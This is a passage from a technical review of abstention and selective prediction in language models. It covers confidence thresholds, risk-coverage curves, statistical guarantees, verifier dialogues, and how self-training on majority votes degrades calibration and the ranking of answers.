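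Fine-tuning did not reliably fix this. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered from 1% to over 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added line made it answer nearly all of them.

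A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had the models answer every question, computed P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, and used labelled answers to convert that probability into an estimate of accuracy. With a threshold of 75%, the system answered 17% of the questions and got 82% of them right. It scored about 48 points per 1,000 questions, compared with 476 for a perfect filter on the same answers. Applying a threshold of 0.75 to the raw P(True) scored about −400. For OLMo 3 7B, the score rose above zero with 200 labelled questions but not with 100.

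### The risk–coverage curve

A threshold gives one coverage and one risk. Moving it from strict to lenient traces a *risk–coverage curve*. In the example, the curve passes through a risk of 5% at 38% coverage, 18% at 66% and 40% at 100%. The area under the curve, or AURC, summarises it in a single number:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Here $r(c)$ is the risk at coverage $c$, and $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of $N$ answers. A lower value is better. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.20. Swapping the third and fourth answers, which puts both errors last, gives 0.13, and a random order gives 0.40 on average.

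Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on how accurate the answers are as well as on how well the score ranks them. On a large set of questions, a model that is right 60% of the time has an AURC of about 0.09 even with a perfect ranking. AURC also averages over the whole curve, including error rates that no user would tolerate, so a developer with a fixed error limit learns more from the coverage at that limit.

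Changing the threshold only moves a system along its risk-coverage curve. Lowering risk at the same coverage requires better answers or a better ranking of them. The loop in *Self-Trained Verification* raised precision and coverage together by revising rejected answers.

### What a guarantee takes

To promise that at most 5% of a system's answers are wrong, a developer usually computes an upper bound on the error rate from a *calibration set*, a sample of questions with known answers that weren't used in training. Picking a threshold that had a 5% error rate in a test isn't enough, because that result may have been lucky.

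Suppose the system accepts $n$ calibration answers and all of them are right. If the true risk is $R$, this happens with probability $(1-R)^n$. Setting that equal to $\delta$, the chance of being misled that the developer is willing to take, gives the bound

$$B = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

If all 60 accepted answers are right and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4.9%, which is just enough to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. If one accepted answer is wrong, the developer needs 93 accepted answers to make the same claim, and if two are wrong, 124. A system that accepts 38% of questions would need about 158 calibration questions to produce 60 accepted answers.

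The general version of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of right and wrong answers. In the example with 1,000 labelled problems, it gives an upper limit on the true risk of about 21% at the first threshold, where the observed risk is 18%, and a little under 8% at the strict threshold, where the observed risk is 5%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses such bounds to choose the threshold. Its method, CIC, computes a bound for each candidate threshold and picks the most lenient one whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the theorem divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 thresholds, meeting a 5% limit requires at least 117 accepted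 answers without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold.

They tested seven open models on two question-answering benchmarks, with semantic entropy over ten samples as the score, and repeated each test on 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. These are the results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Error rate with no filter | Coverage, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
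|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57% | 77% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4% (unattainable in 86 of 100 splits) | 13% |

The average error among accepted answers was within the limit in almost every setting, except in some where CIC rarely found a threshold. In the 14 splits where Vicuna-13B qualified for the 5% limit, its average error was 5.5%, which suggests that some of those splits qualified by luck. The formal guarantee allows this to some extent, because it counts a report of "unattainable" as a success.

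The experiments also depart from the theorem by using the full $\delta$ at every threshold instead of dividing it among them. The stated reason is that the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, but this makes the division unnecessary only if testing stops at the first threshold that fails. The published algorithm tests every threshold and keeps the most lenient one that passes, so the proof doesn't cover it, although its average results look good.

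A guarantee is also only as reliable as the labels behind it. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, which gives Qwen2.5-7B an error rate of 12.5%. Another study of the same model and benchmark, described below, used a language model to compare each answer with the reference, and its published figures imply an error rate of about 40%. Different prompts and questions may explain some of the difference, but a guarantee about similarity scores evidently does not guarantee that answers are true.

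The most serious limitation is that the questions the system is used on must come from the same source as the calibration questions. In the worked example, the strict threshold guarantees an error rate under 8% on the original problems, but on the hard problems 43% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Moon found the same problem on real benchmarks. With P(True) recalibrated on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, another factual benchmark, and did worse than if it had answered none. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the system too cautious instead. A developer can't tell whether the system is accepting too many answers or too few without labels for the new questions.

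### Self-verification against likelihood

A guarantee makes a poor score safe mainly by withholding most of the answers, so the quality of the score determines how useful the system is. Phalod compared self-verification with two scores that cost nothing extra, on multiple-choice questions. The models didn't write answers. Each option got a score from the log-probabilities of its tokens, either averaged or summed, and the model's answer was the option with the highest score. For self-verification, the model then computed P(True) for the answer that the averaged score had picked. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

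| Benchmark | Score | AUROC | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 36.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 14.8% | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Averaged likelihood | 0.593 | 39.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
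| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 25.7% | 35.1% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage at a 10% error rate to 46.3%, from 0.9% with averaged likelihood. Much of that gain arose because averaged likelihood ranked answers barely better than chance. Compared with summed likelihood, self-verification raised coverage by 13 points at a 10% error rate and gave no gain at 20%. On TruthfulQA, self-verification was almost useless at low error rates. One plausible reason is that a model that has learned a misconception also judges it correct when checking.

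Summed likelihood has an advantage unrelated to ranking, because the answers chosen with it appear to be more accurate on ARC-Challenge than those chosen with averaged likelihood. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, self-verification had the better AUROC (0.759 against 0.693), but summed likelihood had the better AURC (0.233 against 0.275). Phalod applied self-verification only to answers chosen with averaged likelihood, so combining it with summed likelihood might work better than using either alone. Summed likelihood may be less useful for free-form answers, because it favours short ones.

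For some models, self-verification was worse than averaged likelihood at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC fell from 0.562 with averaged likelihood to 0.363 with self-verification. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so filtering by this score would be worse than withholding answers at random. The AUROC of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Phalod takes this as evidence that size and reasoning training don't ensure good self-verification. But the test didn't let this model reason, and it got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how it would judge its answers in normal use.

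### Agreement, and training a model to abstain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared filters with *abstention training*, which teaches the model itself to say "I don't know". Because a model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, they set each filter's threshold so that the filtered model answered as many questions as the trained one.

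At equal coverage $c$, a method can have a lower risk because it gives better answers or because it withholds the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. In the worked example, $r_0$ is 0.40, coverage is 0.66 and 280 of the 340 withheld answers are wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.82. Filtering doesn't change any answers, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero, and the formula gives a risk of 18%, as before.

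Training in this comparison used TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

| Method | Withheld questions that the original model got wrong | Gain from better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by average log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
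| Filter by P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Filter by semantic entropy, ten samples | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |

Semantic entropy was as good as the trained model at identifying which questions to leave unanswered, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. P(True) was clearly better than log-probability but much worse than semantic entropy. Agreement among samples therefore seems to be the better abstention score for factual questions, if a developer has the compute to generate ten extra answers per question.

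Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and filtered their answers afterwards. Their best filter was a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state. At the same coverage, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy as the filter, the average advantage was only 0.2 points. Accuracy training and the probe both need reference answers, but computing semantic entropy does not.

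A filter is also easier to adjust. Under TruthRL's rewards, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the reward for abstaining. Raising $r$ from −0.5 to 0.5 moves that threshold from 25% to 75%, which should change coverage a lot, but in eight of the nine settings, coverage differed by less than five points between models trained with different values of $r$. This resembles Moon's result with prompts. Models evidently learn to abstain more readily than they learn when abstaining has the higher expected reward.

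### Deciding before answering

All these methods produce an answer first and then decide whether to give it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide beforehand whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. They had the original model answer each training question five times and used the answer key to label the question as within or beyond the model's ability. They then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched the label.

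On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's decisions scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both kinds of decision equally. Self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. Both methods needed five full answers, while the trained model used about 151 tokens to decide. On science questions, the trained model scored 0.64.

For mathematics, a question counted as within the model's ability if at least one of the five attempts was right. By this standard, a model should attempt a problem it solves one time in five, even though a single answer would be wrong 80% of the time. The model's decision to attempt a question is therefore more useful for saving computation than for ensuring a low error rate. Fine-tuning the models directly on the labels reduced their accuracy on mathematics to about a third of its original level, on average, while reinforcement learning preserved their accuracy.

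### A verifier that asks questions

The tests so far mostly used small open models. On more capable ones, simple statements of confidence are still unreliable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that models usually reported less confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but often reported high confidence in both. For one DeepSeek configuration, average confidence was nearly the same for hallucinated and correct answers.

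*Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) replaces the single verdict with a dialogue. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. Another model, the verifier, may accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, and the prover replies to each challenge. The system gives the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed it during the dialogue.

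The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The last column applies the earlier payoffs of 1 point for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one.

| When the system answers | Model calls | Coverage | Precision | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, with the majority answer | 8 | 100% | 83.3% | 33 |
| All eight samples agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 47 |
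| Sonnet accepts its own argument | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 28 |
| Haiku accepts after at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 39 |
| Three copies of Sonnet debate and agree | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 41 |

When Sonnet played both roles in one call, it accepted every answer unless the prompt required at least one challenge. With that requirement, 70% of the answers it withheld were right, compared with 52% of those that Haiku withheld in the standard version.

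Sedoc and colleagues describe their method as comparable to eight-sample agreement at a fraction of the compute. The less strict version uses fewer calls than eight-sample agreement, but nearly twice as many of its accepted answers are wrong. The stricter version comes closer, with about six calls. At this penalty, even giving the majority answer to every question scores higher than the less strict version.

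The dialogue is more useful when combined with sampling, because the two make different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the stricter dialogue rejected 8 of these answers. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 96.3% were right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, requiring both tests scores 46 points per 100 questions, about the same as requiring agreement alone. With a penalty of 9, it scores 34, compared with 11 for agreement alone.

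Precision was higher with other provers, but precision alone can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller Gemini verifier reached 97.3% precision at 57% coverage. However, the verifier rejected mostly correct answers, since Gemini's answers to the withheld questions were right 91% of the time. Overall precision can also obscure poor results in individual subjects. The accepted answers from that pair were all correct in chemistry and physics, but only 77% were correct in biology, which had just 19 questions.

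On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, the weakest pair got the selection backwards:

| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy when accepted | Accuracy when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59% | 31% |

Sedoc and colleagues' explanation is that Haiku could challenge only what it partly understood and accepted arguments it could not evaluate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro selected much better, but 59% is still far below the 75% that a penalty of 3 requires, and they would have lost about 33 points per 100 questions. The paper describes the collapse of the accuracy gap between accepted and withheld answers as a "ground-truth-free signal" that the task is beyond the verifier's ability, but measuring that gap requires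 labels showing which answers were right.

### Answers with a certificate

A system can rewrite a solution to make it easier to check, rather than argue about it. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) turns each solution into a series of small steps. Each step must list everything that changes and justify the change by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Separate language-model judges check each step, and the system certifies an answer only if every step passes, sometimes after repairs. An assumption that goes unnoticed in ordinary prose should then appear as an unjustified change.

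They tested Theoria on 185 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, using a solver that could search the web. They also tested simpler judges, which read the whole solution and gave it a confidence score. In the table, "Opus" is a judge based on Claude Opus and "Codex" is one based on GPT-5.5.

| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Precision | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
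| All 185 | 155 | 30 | 83.8% | 65 | −115 |
| The 105 that Theoria certified | 96 | 9 | 91.4% | 69 | 15 |
| The 105 that Opus rated highest | 97 | 8 | 92.4% | 73 | 25 |
| The 105 that Codex rated highest | 98 | 7 | 93.3% | 77 | 35 |
| The 148 that Opus certified when told it could abstain | 134 | 14 | 90.5% | 92 | 8 |
| The 109 accepted by at least two of Theoria, Opus and Codex | 102 | 7 | 93.6% | 81 | 39 |

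Theoria roughly halved the solver's error rate, but so did a single judge reading the whole solution, and the differences in precision between them could easily be due to chance. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that the judge that was allowed to abstain let through 14 wrong answers, while Theoria let through 9. The judge also let through 38 more right answers, which outweighs the extra mistakes unless a wrong answer does over seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

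They also report 100% precision when all nine answers that disagreed with the answer key are credited as defensible. That is too generous, because when four other models reviewed the nine disputes, the reviews clearly favoured Theoria in two cases, favoured the answer key in one and were ambiguous in six.

The stronger case for Theoria is that people can inspect its reasoning and that it catches some errors a general reading misses. In a test with 95 proofs that each contained one planted error, step-by-step judges found 94.7% of the errors and a judge reading the whole proof found 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the rates were 90.6% and 62.5%. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misapplied theorems. A certificate is therefore most useful when someone will read it or when solutions are likely to rest on unstated assumptions.

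## What self-training does to the score used for abstaining

Training a model on its own majority votes makes those votes less reliable for deciding when to abstain after deployment. A developer might want to withhold answers on which the votes are split, but the training rewards the model for agreeing with itself, so agreement grows on right and wrong answers alike and becomes less useful for telling them apart. The same can happen to token certainty and the model's own verdicts if training rewards them.

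### How two different votes become the same

Suppose a model gives the right answer to problem A in 80% of samples and the same wrong answer to problem B in 50%. If the system returns only answers with a vote share above 65%, it answers A correctly and abstains on B.

Each round of training to the optimum of the majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the model. With $\beta = 1$, the odds start at 4 to 1 on problem A and 1 to 1 on problem B, and grow 2.72-fold per round.

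| Round | Vote share on A (right) | Vote share on B (wrong) | Chance that A's answer gets more votes than B's in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 52% |

Ties count as half, so the last column is the AUROC of an eight-sample vote on this pair. After five rounds, both votes are unanimous about 93% of the time, and no threshold on eight votes separates them. The underlying probabilities still differ slightly, but detecting the difference would take hundreds of samples. The old 65% threshold now accepts both answers, so the error rate among accepted answers rises from 0 to 50%.

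Real training also changes the model's answers and can turn wrong majorities into right ones. A model can therefore become more accurate while its score becomes worse at ranking answers. In the running example, the model was right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepted 66% of the answers, of which 18% were wrong. Suppose self-training raised accuracy to 70% but left the score unable to rank answers. The error rate would then be 30% at any coverage. A developer who must answer every question would prefer the trained model, while one who can withhold a third of the answers would prefer the original.

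### Confidence rises whether or not accuracy does

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, measured calibration in existing models that had trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems without answers. They used the average token probability of a response as its confidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base on an easier and a harder benchmark:

| Reward | MATH-500: accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
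|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.6% | 0.911 | 0.305 | 13.8% | 0.911 | 0.773 |
| Self-certainty | 83.2% | 0.964 | 0.132 | 20.0% | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Low entropy | 79.0% | 0.967 | 0.177 | 14.2% | 0.960 | 0.818 |
| Majority vote | 78.2% | 0.962 | 0.180 | 12.1% | 0.943 | 0.822 |

Mean confidence rose in 44 of 45 comparisons across three models, five benchmarks and these three rewards. Calibration error fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons on the two easier benchmarks, where accuracy mostly rose by more than confidence did. On three years of AIME problems, where accuracy changed little, calibration error rose in 24 of 27 comparisons. Calibration therefore mostly got worse on the hard problems, where a system most needs to abstain.

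In this table, ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy, so it doesn't measure ranking, and the paper doesn't give AUROC for these models.

Self-training can also widen the gap between vote share and accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, one with majority votes and one with the answer key. The average vote share, which equals the average majority-vote reward, started 0.09 above accuracy. The gap grew to 0.15 with majority-vote training but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with the answer key. The additional agreement was on problems where the majority answer was wrong. In most of He and colleagues' single-problem training runs, the model likewise became more confident without any change in whether it was right.

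### What happens to the ranking

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of AUROC under majority-vote training is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two methods for training models to state their confidence. One uses the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty, but replaces the reference answer with the majority answer. The other is their own method, TTCL, which uses the vote share as the target for confidence and keeps that target nearly fixed. They trained models with both methods on each test's questions, without the answers.

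| Model and test | AUROC before | Majority answer as target | TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.652 | 0.574 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.703 | 0.554 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 0.651 | 0.735 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 0.642 | 0.744 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.624 | 0.553 | 0.752 |
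| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.798 |

With the majority answer as the target, AUROC got worse in six of the eight comparisons, but ECE improved in six, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the scores had mostly improved. The target is 1 for every majority answer, however narrow the majority, which trains the model to be as confident in a wrong majority answer as in a correct one. The larger model's gains on mathematics show that this doesn't always make the ranking worse.

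Outcome rewards can also make a model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this follows from the training objective. Suppose a model's best answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time. The model maximises its accuracy by giving that answer every time, which raises the answer's vote share to 100% although it is still wrong 40% of the time.

But training on correct answers seems less harmful to the ranking. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), outcome rewards alone raised a Llama model's accuracy from 19% to 31%, and its AUROC reached 0.81. Adding a calibration reward kept AUROC higher at every checkpoint than outcome rewards alone did. The evidence on RLCR with real labels is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on AMC from 0.651 to 0.866, while Wang and colleagues found no increase after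 training the same model on a different set of problems.

### Can rewarding confidence improve calibration?

van Niekerk and colleagues report that it can. Their method, RLSF, trains a model on rankings of its own responses by confidence. They tried two ways of doing this. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a reward model fitted to the rankings, and DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

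| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy, PPO | ECE before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
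| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

PPO lowered calibration error in four of the six comparisons, but DPO raised it in five. The claim that RLSF improves calibration on every task is therefore too strong, even for PPO.

The biggest improvement, on ARC Easy, probably came from correcting underconfidence. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3 points on average, so most of its 16-point calibration error must have come from too little confidence. A reward that raises confidence was appropriate there. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error fell by 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 6.7, so higher accuracy could explain the drop without the model becoming more cautious. The paper gives one example in which confidence in a wrong answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712, but one example can't show how often this happened.

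These results are compatible with the growing overconfidence in the other experiments. The two Qwen base models that Zhang and colleagues tested started with confidence above 0.9 and much lower accuracy, so higher confidence could only help if accuracy rose faster. Zhang and colleagues also measured confidence over whole responses, while RLSF uses only the answer tokens. In RLSF, the original model produces the rankings before training starts, so the policy can't keep raising its own target. Training length alone is unlikely to explain the different results, because vote shares became more overconfident within the 26-step run by Wilson and colleagues.

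*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also warns that confidence rewards can stop tracking correctness when they are optimised. The RLSF results don't contradict this, because they include no AUROC. Improving calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking. For example, the method in *CALIBER* (2026) had the lowest ECE on all four benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the best or equal-best AUROC on only two.

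### Learning from wrong predictions

Self-assessment can improve during training if the model's predictions meet an outside result. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, who are a separate team at Salesforce, asked a model to predict whether each of its responses would succeed before a verifier scored it. They then gave more weight to responses for which the prediction was wrong:

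$$\ell_{\text{PH}} = (1+\alpha\,\xi)\,\ell_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary training loss for the response, and $\xi$ is 1 if the prediction and the result disagree and 0 otherwise. The prediction receives no reward, so it can improve only because the same parameters produce both the responses and the predictions.

The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions. The last two columns are averages over the final five training steps.

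| Responses given extra weight | Average accuracy | Predicted successes that failed | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| Random | 65.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Wrongly predicted ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 65.7% | 20.9% | 21.8% |

If a system answers only when the model predicts success, its selective risk is the share of those predictions that turn out to be wrong. At the start of training, this was about 75% in every run. Ordinary training alone more than halved it, largely because more responses were right. Giving extra weight to wrong predictions reduced it further, but giving extra weight to every failure achieved most of that reduction without using the predictions.

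The paper doesn't report coverage alongside this risk. On these tasks the model rarely predicted failure, so a system using its predictions would have withheld few answers. In a separate experiment on conversations, a model trained with $\alpha = 2$ had a risk of 2.5%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training, but it had come to predict failure almost every time, and a system that accepts almost no answers can easily make few mistakes.

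The method used outside feedback throughout. For science questions and tool use, the verifier compared responses with references, so its scores were outcome labels. In the conversations, a language-model judge scored each turn after seeing what happened next. The results are good evidence that training needn't damage self-assessment, but they don't show that a model can improve its self-assessment without outside feedback.

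### Keeping the reward and the abstention score apart

Freezing the target has the most direct support. In TTCL, the model answers each question 32 times, and the majority answer determines the reward for the reasoning and the answer. A separate reward applies only to the confidence tokens:

$$r_{\text{cal}} = -(c-\tilde p)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $\tilde p$ is the answer's vote share in a stored record. The record starts with the original model's votes, and after each pass through the questions it moves 1% of the way towards the current votes. After ten passes, the original votes still have about 90% of the weight.

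This raised AUROC in all 23 comparisons that started from models without calibration training. When Zhang and colleagues used current votes instead, they found AIME problems on which both the vote share and the stated confidence rose towards 1 for a wrong answer. They show four such problems, which illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is.

TTCL needs no answer key for its updates, but it trains and tests on the same questions, so the model may partly learn to repeat the original vote share for each question. The main comparisons do not include that vote share as a score, so it is unclear whether training adds anything beyond storing it. Vote shares also do not replace good labels. When applied to a Qwen3-8B model that RLCR had already calibrated with correct answers, TTCL slightly lowered AUROC on three of five mathematics tests.

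A developer could instead keep the original model as a frozen verifier and use a signal that training never rewarded. On four mathematics tests, P(True) from the untrained Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.670 for its stated confidence. But these scores were for the untrained model's answers, and self-training may lead to mistakes that the frozen verifier is less likely to detect, as happened with the frozen judge in the integration experiments by Simonds and colleagues. Computing P(True) with the trained model is riskier than using the frozen verifier, because self-training has changed the parameters that produce the verdict.

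Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, the votes became more overconfident while the model was still improving, so the checkpoint with the highest accuracy may already have a poor abstention score. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often majority answers change between steps, which requires no labels. A developer could use this to see when the votes have settled, but not whether the answers are right. The paper classified 53.8% of problems as degraded and 0.2% as learned for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the end of training on MATH-500. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

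Whichever score the developer uses, they need to recalibrate the threshold on labelled questions after training, because the old threshold may accept far more wrong answers. They can reuse the old calibration questions and reference answers to grade the trained model's responses, provided that those questions stayed out of training. But recalibration can't restore a lost ranking. If every vote is unanimous, all answers get the same score, so any threshold accepts either all of them or none.

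### The missing measurement

None of these papers reports coverage at a fixed error rate after label-free training. Without that figure, we can't tell whether higher accuracy makes up for a less informative score.

An experiment could train three copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one by majority vote, one by certainty and one by an answer key. Researchers would save each copy before training, at its peak accuracy and well after the peak, then test every checkpoint on the same held-out questions. They would report how many questions each checkpoint could answer at error rates of 5% and 10%. Setting the abstention thresholds on a separate labelled set would keep lucky choices from inflating the results.

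For each checkpoint, developers should compare its own vote share, token certainty and P(True) with the original model's vote share and P(True) for the same answers. They should report results separately for questions where training changed the answer, because the original model's vote share tends to be low there even when the new answer is right. If the original model's scores allow more coverage than the trained model's, developers should keep a copy of the original to decide when to abstain. If neither set of scores allows as much coverage as the untrained system, self-training has made the system worse for anyone who needs a low error rate, even if its benchmark accuracy has improved.
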